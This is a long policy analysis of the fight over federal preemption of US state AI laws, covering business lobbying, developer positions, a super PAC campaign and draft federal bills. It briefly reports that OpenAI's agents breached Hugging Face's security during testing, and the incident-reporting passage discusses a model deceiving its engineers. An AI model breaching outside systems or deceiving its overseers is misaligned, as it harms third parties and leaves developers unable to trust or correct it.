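The US Chamber of Commerce is the country's largest business lobby. In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of its technology center asked Congress for a single national framework and gave three examples of state overreach: Colorado's act, a rule by California's privacy regulator that lets consumers opt out of some automated decisions, and a bill on Governor Hochul's desk, which they did not name but was probably the RAISE Act.

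They did not mention SB 53, although Newsom had signed it seven weeks earlier. Their typical example of someone harmed is a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI, but SB 53 does not apply to such businesses. They cite a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use less AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California.

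Crenshaw and Richards also want states to keep enforcing their discrimination, privacy and consumer protection laws. So the Chamber objects to rules written specifically for AI. An applicant could still sue an employer under ordinary discrimination law, but the employer would not have to assess its hiring tool beforehand.

After Colorado passed its AI act in 2024, the software industry association SIIA initially hoped to fix the act with state legislators before it took effect, rather than have it overridden (*Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*).

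### The job losses predicted for Colorado

The figures that opponents of Colorado's act quote most come from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group that promotes free enterprise. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, predicted that because of the act, the state would lose roughly 40,000 jobs, over $4 billion in GDP and nearly $7 billion in economic output in 2030 alone. The two dollar figures can't be added together, because output includes GDP as well as what businesses sell to each other.

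The paper assumes that the act would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. It did not measure what the act would cost businesses. It used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate how the assumed increase would reduce hiring, investment and sales. Health care accounts for over 13,300 of the estimated job losses, real estate for over 11,000 and finance for nearly 10,000.

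Young and colleagues call 1% "highly conservative" and say they chose it partly because there was little data. At that rate, a hospital group with $1 billion in annual costs would spend an extra $10 million every year, mostly on assessing and documenting software. Colorado's roughly 259,000 health care workers earn about $76,400 on average, so 1% of their wages alone is nearly $200 million. That is twice Young and colleagues' upper estimate of what the act would cost human resources departments across all industries in the state. The comparison is rough, since the act also covered medical decisions, but it suggests that 1% is closer to a high guess than a low one.

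The same study contains several other estimates, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

| What the authors assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Human resources costs rise by $99.4 million | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The tech sector adds about 40% less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
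| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The venture capital figures come from research on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. It found that after the GDPR, the number of weekly deals fell by at least 17% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The Colorado estimate applies these percentages to the state's venture investment, which was expected to grow by $292 million in 2026. A 17% cut to that growth is about $50 million.

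They got from 764 lost jobs to 30,359 by applying the 40% cut to the growth of the whole technology sector, which they estimated at a fifth of the state's economy. A drop in the size of venture deals is poor evidence for a cut that broad, because the sector includes many established companies that do not depend on venture capital, and the GDPR applied to nearly every business in Europe that handled personal data. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) nonetheless cited the resulting figures, 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion, against the act.

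Crenshaw and Richards of the US Chamber used the institute's method to calculate that applying rules like Colorado's nationwide would mean 92,000 fewer jobs. They added that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, which on a national scale could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs. That is the largest job figure in the campaign, but the institute did not project the 1% decline behind it, and nobody else estimated it. The institute took the 1% from another think tank's study of Florida, described it as an assumption, and showed what would follow if the same thing happened in Colorado.

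Young and colleagues say they mostly leave out the act's effects on consumers, so their totals don't count the benefit to people who would have avoided an unfair rejection. Complying with the act would certainly have cost businesses more than ignoring the problem did, but nobody can check the forecasts now because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

Critics of frontier safety laws have relied less on numbers like these, probably because the totals would be smaller. As a rough calculation, if fifteen large developers each spent $5 million a year complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the national total would be $75 million, less than the institute's upper estimate for human resources departments in Colorado alone. The more serious economic objection is that these laws could slow AI research, which a count of compliance staff would not measure.

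### What Governor Polis wanted

Governor Polis's criticism of the law was the most useful to the campaign, because he had signed it. In his signing statement in May 2024, he warned that the law would create a "complex regulatory regime". By June 2025 he was calling for "a strong national policy governing AI consumer protection that supersedes state law". That August he called a special session to amend the act, but legislators could agree only to delay it.

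Polis asked for a national consumer protection policy together with preemption of the state laws it would replace. The December order offers only preemption, attacking Colorado's act without giving Coloradans any federal protection in its place. However, according to the headline of an article that Republicans cite for Polis's views, he also supported a federal moratorium. That would have stopped state AI laws without necessarily replacing them, so he may have been willing to accept a gap in protection.

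His complaint was about consumer protection rules, so it does not carry over easily to SB 53.

The replacement law that Polis signed in May 2026 gave businesses much of what they had asked for. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that developers are no longer liable when customers use their systems in unintended ways. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. If a decision breaks state discrimination law, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, and companies cannot use a contract to shift the cost of their own discrimination onto someone else.

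### The Evans and Langworthy letter

On February 19, 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to include Colorado's act, the RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144 in his department's list of onerous state laws (Evans, 2026). They sent a copy of the letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi.

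They object to each law for a different reason. They call Colorado's requirements vague, duplicative and technically infeasible, quote Polis, and repeat the prediction of 40,000 lost jobs. They say the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator" and may violate the Commerce Clause. They criticize Local Law 144 for making employers test hiring tools for disparate impact. They admit that it is a city ordinance but still want it on the list, so they take the order's phrase "State AI laws" to cover city laws too.

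The omission of SB 53 is probably insignificant. The two wrote as representatives "whose home states have enacted new regulations", and neither represents California. They also told Lutnick that their list was not comprehensive. They would have left out the RAISE Act too if they had wanted to spare frontier safety laws. Their argument against that act would apply to SB 53 with few changes, because California's rules cover the same companies and have a similar effect outside the state.

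The representatives' account of the RAISE Act is unreliable. They say that it requires annual audits, but its sponsor had dropped third-party audits before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. They cite a May 2025 press release from Governor Hochul for the act's requirements and quote criticism from the same month, before the bill passed. By February 2026 Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to narrow the act further, so the representatives were attacking a stricter law than the one New York was about to have.

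Their letter is still the clearest request to put both kinds of law on the federal list. But according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026), Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, thought the most likely targets were Colorado's act and an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, neither of which is a frontier safety law.

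### OpenAI

OpenAI asked for protection from state frontier safety rules before any state had passed one. In March 2025 it proposed that companies that voluntarily let a federal institute test their models should get "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that avoiding the state rules was part of the incentive to participate.

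That August, while California legislators were working on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would have left SB 53 in place but let companies satisfy it through European or federal commitments.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was praising the state laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes this as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice, and Congress then adopts it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane says those laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments,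 incident reports and independent audits. He warns states against adding much else or taking on national security reviews that he thinks federal experts should handle.

In August 2026 OpenAI even asked California to add rules to SB 53. It wanted developers to promptly notify any organization whose security their models breached during development or testing, as OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face's that July. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought preventing accidents was only part of the motive. A large company can comply with a new rule more easily than a small rival can, though SB 53's revenue threshold already spares most small rivals.

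In September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, saying that OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds mandatory audits. He also endorsed four more California bills and admitted that the company had earlier declined to back some of them.

OpenAI supports state laws "until Congress acts", but it is less clear what it wants to happen to them afterwards. In July Lehane wrote of a "single national frontier safety regime", which suggests that SB 53 would eventually give way, but also that federal and state efforts should reinforce one another. He named youth protection, energy and AI education as areas where states should keep experimenting. Discrimination was not among his examples, but he did not ask Congress to override discrimination laws either.

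OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, relies on tests and trained assessors that mostly do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that Congress could remove the state laws with one sentence of legislation but would need years to build a replacement. If Congress removes the state laws first, developers might be subject to neither until the replacement is ready.

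### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic also accepts that a federal law could one day displace state frontier safety laws, but sets stricter conditions. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that Congress should not preempt any state law unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own proposal, which includes independent evaluation of the most capable models and penalties that grow with a developer's global revenue.

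Even then, Anthropic would limit preemption to the specific tasks Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It wants preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Under its proposal, courts could not infer that Congress had taken over all AI regulation, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still face claims under state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says states should keep regulating subjects outside the federal law, such as child safety and consumer protection.

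Under this proposal, Congress could override only frontier safety laws, the kind that Anthropic supports. Colorado's law and Local Law 144 would stay in force. The US Chamber wants nearly the reverse. However, Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched the framework. A draft federal bill from the company, leaked in October 2026, would have overridden some state laws.

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, cited Anthropic's position as a sign that the private sector had "started to sour" on preemption. Anthropic is a weak example, because it had supported several state transparency laws and was never a leading advocate of overriding them. OpenAI's change of tone would have been a better example.

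xAI has shown its preferences mainly through its lawsuits. The American Prospect reports that its parent company, SpaceX, also lists the RAISE Act as a business risk in corporate filings. That is a much weaker signal than a lawsuit, since companies tend to list any rule that might cost them money. It is less clear which state laws Google and Meta most want Congress to override.

### The super PAC that targeted Alex Bores

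Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and wants one national AI rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

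The super PAC planned to start in California, Illinois, Ohio and New York, where legislators were writing AI bills. Its list did not include Colorado, which had the best-known algorithmic discrimination law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the super PAC was a direct response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). That role began with SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024.

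In November 2025 the group named its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, gave the act as their reason, calling it "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win, according to Newsio (2025). They may also have chosen Bores because he was running for an open seat in a district with many journalists.

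Their first advertisement, in December, did attack the RAISE Act, claiming that the bill would crush innovation and eliminate jobs in New York. It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, in an orange jumpsuit to discredit Bores's supporters in the effective altruism movement. The group spent nearly $120,000 on the advertisement, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

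The second advertisement, on which the group had spent $326,000 by late January, was about immigration. It accused Bores, a former employee of the data company Palantir, of making money from technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because he objected to it, and he sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Fortune reported that by June another ad was calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

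In the Politico article *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Vlasto explained the choice of subject by saying that ICE was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary. AI safety rules were popular with the voters he needed to persuade, so attacking those rules would have been a poor way to beat Bores. At the same time, the group spent more than $700,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whose website promised "America's AI dominance", but the ad did not mention AI.

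The advertisements are therefore bad evidence of what the donors wanted, and the group's statements are better. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the ads were really aimed at other legislators, with the first showing them what would anger Leading the Future and the second showing them what would happen next. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology, called the campaign "terrifying", but added that industry pressure had also made legislators in different states more willing to help each other.

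Public First, a network that supports stronger AI rules, soon spent about $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Rogelberg counts $19 million for Bores from all the groups favoring regulation. Most of the difference may be the $3.5 million that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, pledged separately. Anthropic had announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has also given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network.

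Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said before the primary, "We win either way." After winning, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so it is hard to call the result a victory over frontier safety laws.

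The spending may not have caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favorite, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future made him famous. On the same day, Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate after campaigning against AI money. The White House had opposed his frontier safety bill.

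The group had also stopped fighting the law itself by then. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reports that Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. It still kept spending millions against him, and largely ignored Lasher, who had supported the same bill. This suggests the group wanted to make an example of the politician who led the effort, rather than remove every supporter of the RAISE Act from politics. It accepted a modest frontier safety law but wanted to discourage legislators from proposing a stricter one.

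Lehane says OpenAI supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against the act's author. Although the donations came from Brockman and his wife rather than the company, that would reassure few state legislators considering a frontier safety bill.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, about 42% of everything they spent on congressional primaries. They were much more cautious afterwards, as voters turned against data centers. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The group had just over $20 million left after the election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October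 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

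## How the wording of a bill decides which laws fall

A politician can complain about one state law and back a bill that removes another. Courts apply a statute's words and consult its sponsors' speeches, if at all, only when the words are unclear. For example, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a large AI bill. *What They Are Saying*, a collection of endorsements from her office, quotes Mike Davis of the Article III Project praising the bill for carrying out Trump's policy against "algorithmic discrimination" mandates. Yet the bill's first outline would have displaced frontier safety laws and left discrimination laws in place.

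### Four kinds of preemption clause

A blanket ban stops states from enforcing laws that single out AI, whatever harm those laws address, but leaves in place laws that treat AI like any other tool. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 took this form.

A ban on state regulation of AI development covers only rules on how companies build and test models. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, works this way. Such a ban would block a state rule on training a model, but not one on using that model to reject job applicants.

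A conflict clause displaces a state law only where that law conflicts with something in the federal act, so the clause's reach depends on the rest of the act. If Congress makes no rule about hiring tools, a state rule about them has little to conflict with. The Kids Online Safety Act, which is one part of Blackburn's bill, contains such a clause.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Kids Online Safety Act part of the bill also lets states give minors greater protection, which makes its conflict clause a floor. Without that added permission, a company could argue that a stricter state rule upsets a balance Congress chose.

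The table shows how each clause would affect four state duties if Congress also required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, as the June draft would, but made no rule about hiring tools.

| State duty | Blanket ban | Development ban | Conflict clause | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer assesses a hiring system's impact and notifies applicants (Colorado's 2024 act) | Falls | Stands | Stands | Stands |
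| Employer gets a yearly bias audit of its hiring tool (Local Law 144) | Falls | Probably stands | Stands | Stands |
| Developer publishes a safety framework (SB 53) | Falls | Falls | Stands unless it contradicts the federal version | Stands and can be stricter |
| Developer reports a serious incident within 72 hours (RAISE Act) | Falls | Probably falls for an unreleased model, unclear for a released one | Probably stands | Stands |

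New York's 72-hour deadline is the hardest case to decide under a conflict clause. A developer that reports within 72 hours obeys both laws, but it could still argue that Congress chose 15 days to give engineers time to investigate, and that New York's deadline interferes with that choice. A clause that made the federal rule a floor would rule out this argument by letting states set stricter deadlines.

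None of the four clauses removes the discrimination duties while keeping the frontier ones, even though the December order criticized Colorado. To remove only the discrimination duties, Congress would need a clause about how people use AI. The White House suggested one in March 2026, alongside a ban on state rules about AI development.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that year's tax and spending bill. The first version, quoted in Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025), barred states and their political subdivisions for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". That last term describes the tools covered by discrimination laws. Political subdivisions include cities, so the bill would also have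 blocked enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144, whereas the wording of the December order leaves it open to argument whether city laws are covered.

The House passed a revised version on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, it covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. States could also keep laws that promoted AI and general laws that did not single out AI. These exceptions would have saved neither frontier safety laws nor algorithmic discrimination laws. Colorado's act, Local Law 144 and SB 53 all rely on civil penalties and are specifically about AI.

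The moratorium's stated aim was to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities, and noted that the moratorium would apply to rules on hiring, housing and government benefits. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so the moratorium would have affected discrimination laws first. California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but could not have enforced it until 2035.

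Senators shortened the ban to five years as a compromise and tried to make certain federal funds depend on states not enforcing their AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the provision.

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) treats the vote as a clear rejection of a decade-long federal moratorium. The Center for American Progress argues instead that the moratorium failed because it had to fit into budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but restricts what they can contain. The vote count supports the second view to some extent. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so even supporters must have voted to remove it, presumably once they knew it had lost. Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter, soon promised to bring the idea back.

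The vote still affected later bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent the following months looking for a Democrat willing to cosponsor a preemption bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the moratorium as replacing the state laws with "essentially nothing", and any bill that needed Democratic votes would have to offer more.

### The White House framework of March 2026

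On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative proposal that the December order had called for. The four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names no state law. It calls for Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and lists what states should and should not be able to do.

States would keep their power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning for data centers and over their own governments' use of AI. But Congress should stop them from doing three things:

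- regulating AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon"
- unduly burdening people's use of AI for "activity that would be lawful if performed without AI"
- penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models

The rule on development has no exception for laws that impose only a light burden. SB 53 burdens large developers very little, but that would not help California if a court decided that requiring a safety framework counts as regulating development.

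Discrimination laws would be open to challenge under the rule on use. An employer can lawfully read job applications by hand without paying for a yearly audit, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires one if the employer uses software that substantially replaces human discretion. Opponents could call this a burden on using AI for an otherwise lawful activity. The city could answer that one audit a year is not an *undue* burden. The third prohibition would reach a different part of Colorado's approach, developers' liability for discrimination by their customers.

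Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* argues that "undue burden" and "generally applicable" have no settled meaning in preemption law. Courts use "undue burden" in commerce clause cases, where the *Pike* test weighs the burden against a law's local benefits. The White House proposal mentions only the burden, so a state law could survive a constitutional challenge and still be preempted by a statute that copied the proposal.

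The phrase about general laws is just as ambiguous. A law requiring bias audits of hiring tools applies the general principle that employers may not discriminate, but its text covers only automated tools. Just Security asks whether the principle or the text determines if such a law is general, and expects both Colorado's act and frontier safety laws to be preempted. That seems right for frontier laws, but a state could better defend a modest audit or notice requirement, because the framework protects consumer laws and prohibits only undue burdens on use.

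States would get little federal regulation in return. Under the framework, Congress would require AI platforms to protect children, but the framework sets no federal rule against algorithmic discrimination and opposes creating any new body to regulate AI. PBS News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reports that the framework does not address catastrophic risks such as out-of-control AI agents. Its closest provision recommends that national security agencies have enough technical staff to understand frontier models and plan for security concerns.

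### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn released her own draft, the nearly 300-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House framework. Its full title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". Blackburn had criticized Cruz and others for trying to limit state regulation without a federal law to replace it, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Her draft would create a great deal of federal law, including a duty of care for AI developers and a right to sue them over defective products.

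The preemption in Sen. Marsha Blackburn's proposal is much narrower than the "one federal rulebook for AI" she called for in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her office's December 2025 outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, required large frontier developers to write safety protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, it preempted state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which describes SB 53 almost exactly. Another section largely displaced state laws on digital replicas of people's voices and faces. No section displaced state rules on hiring or lending tools, and the outline preserved "any generally applicable law".

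It is unclear whether the March draft kept the frontier clause. The press release accompanying the draft mentions a federal program for evaluating advanced AI, but neither the reporting duties nor the matching preemption. The draft did keep the protection for general laws. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) notes that this went against expectations created by the December order. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* advises clients to keep their state compliance programs because many bias-audit and transparency laws might remain in force.

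That advice doesn't depend on whether a bias-audit law counts as "generally applicable". A savings clause protects laws that another part of the bill would displace, so if nothing in the bill displaces bias-audit laws, they remain in force without one.

Blackburn's bill would itself require some bias audits. The December outline covered high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment and education, and protected characteristics "including political affiliation". Latham & Watkins says the March version would require an annual outside audit for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Blackburn's main concern is bias against conservatives, but the method has a lot in common with New York City's bias audits.

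### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is formally introduced. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Bullock reports that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, helped persuade Trahan.

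The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the preemption clause, section 121, as covering state and local rules "specifically targeting" the development of AI models. The draft says "specifically regulating", which may reach further, since a law can regulate development without aiming at it. States could not adopt, keep in effect or enforce such rules for three years. They would keep their general laws, common law remedies such as product liability claims, and laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

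The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. This includes setting its training objectives, training it or changing its weights, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. SB 53 requires companies to describe that decision in their safety frameworks, so the core of the law would be preempted.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) uses the gentler word "federalize" for what the draft bill would do to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It uses "preempt" for California's AB 2013, on training data, and for part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself makes no such distinction. In both cases the state would lose the power to enforce its own rule, but Congress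 would replace the frontier safety laws with similar duties, while AB 2013 would have no general federal replacement and watermarking would become a voluntary standard.

Most discrimination laws would survive because they regulate use. Local Law 144 sets requirements that employers must meet before they use a hiring tool, and Colorado's laws require deployers to notify the people affected. Sparing these laws reverses the emphasis of the December order, most likely because the bill needs Democratic votes. A Democrat could defend trading state safety frameworks for federal ones, but would have found it much harder to defend removing protections against biased hiring for nothing in return.

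### What large developers would have to do instead

The federal duties closely follow those in SB 53, with the same revenue threshold for large developers, the same kinds of published documents and the same deadlines for incident reports. Those reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department whose budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

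The main addition is an audit requirement. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, large developers would need an outside auditor to check whether they had complied and whether their safety measures were adequate. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke their licenses. State attorneys general could request the confidential reports and help enforce the federal rules.

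Under the federal draft, fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. In the earlier example, where a laboratory skipped outside testing that its framework had promised, California could recover at most $1 million. A similar violation that continued for 60 days could bring fines of up to $60 million under the federal draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies one case where the draft might be weaker. The draft caps a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws have no clear daily cap, so several violations on the same day might bring larger fines under the state laws.

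The draft also leaves a gap in incident reporting. Under the California and New York laws, the same laboratory would have to report it if its model deceived its engineers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft's definition of an incident does not include such deception. With the state duties suspended, the laboratory might not have had to report it to anyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, includes deception.

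Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, mainly because it would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. SB 53 lists the topics that companies' published frameworks must cover but sets no standard for how well they cover them. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a bare, vague one. Under the draft, Commerce could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

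Illinois has a similar problem with audits. Under SB 315, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. A federal agency that licensed auditors could set rules on conflicts of interest and remove bad auditors.

These advantages depend on an agency that wants to use its powers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The draft also has weaknesses. It doesn't clearly explain what happens if an auditor finds a company's safety measures inadequate. Its whistleblower section protects people who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Trahan's office has indicated it may fix both problems.

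Bullock nonetheless concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because its preemption would reach well beyond the laws Congress was replacing.

### Where development ends and use begins

How much state law the June draft would preempt depends on what "specifically regulating" means. Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase, so courts would have to compare it with the wording of other statutes. It is narrower than ERISA's "relate to", but probably broader than the "expressly regulates" in CAN-SPAM, the federal law on junk email. CAN-SPAM's wording has courts look at what a state law regulates on its face, whereas under the draft they might look at what the law does in practice.

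The Supreme Court took the practical approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for running slaughterhouses, and California had banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from certain pigs. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. It reasoned that if such bans were allowed, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales. A state could try the same thing with AI by banning the *use* of any model whose developer had not trained it in a certain way.

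Small differences in drafting could decide whether a bias audit requirement is preempted. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, so it regulates use. If the city instead required the vendor to run the same test before selling the tool, the law would probably regulate development. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio, so nobody has to retrain the tool. A law that did set one would be more likely to be preempted, since retraining might be the only realistic way to reach it.

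Colorado's replacement law is harder to classify. Bullock lists it among the laws the draft would almost certainly preempt. This is plausible for the documentation that developers must provide, which covers training data as well as intended uses. It is less convincing for the notices that deployers must give, because the draft expressly preserves laws on use. A court could strike down only the developers' duties, though deployers would then have less information to work with.

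Children's chatbot laws raise the same difficulty. Many of them regulate the company that offers the chatbot, so they seem to regulate the use of AI. Such a law should survive if an operator can comply by adding a filter or an age check, but a court might treat it as a rule on development if the operator can comply only by retraining the model. For this reason, Bullock is unsure whether the draft would preempt Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. He is more confident that it would preempt the parts of a Texas law that prohibit developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. General criminal laws against such material would remain in force.

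A few parts of the frontier safety laws might survive preemption. Under SB 53, a developer may have to report an incident involving a model that the public has been using for months, but the draft's definition of development covers only what happens before deployment. California could argue that this reporting requirement regulates deployed models, so the draft doesn't preempt it. The sponsors clearly want one federal reporting system, but their clause may not be enough to establish it.

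A state rule on a laboratory's internal use of a model could count as a rule on development, depending on how courts read "deployment" in the federal draft. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A laboratory might use its most powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it, and if courts followed SB 53's definition, all of that use would come before deployment. Just Security adds that some AI agents may fine-tune their own parameters while they work, so that development and use happen at the same time.

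### Objections and the sponsors' answers

The House Democratic Commission on AI, set up by Trahan's own party, objected that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock replies that nobody had introduced a federal bill that met the moment better. That is a fair defense of the federal duties, but a state legislator could accept it and still object to losing the power to go further.

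Safety groups focused on that loss. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill would turn state laws from a floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption, telling Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts".

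Carson's objection is mostly about laws that states have not written yet. The frontier laws in force are modest, and the federal duties would match or exceed much of what they require. But SB 53 and its successors were meant as a start, and if Congress passed the draft soon, states could not build on them from 2027 through 2029. For example, California probably could not have enforced the breach-notification rule that OpenAI asked it to add to SB 53.

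The sponsors' main answer is the three-year limit. Trahan's office argues that it would force Congress to revisit the subject and consider how the technology and the case law had changed. Congress would have to vote to extend the ban. If it did nothing, the states would get their powers back, which gives the companies a reason to keep negotiating.

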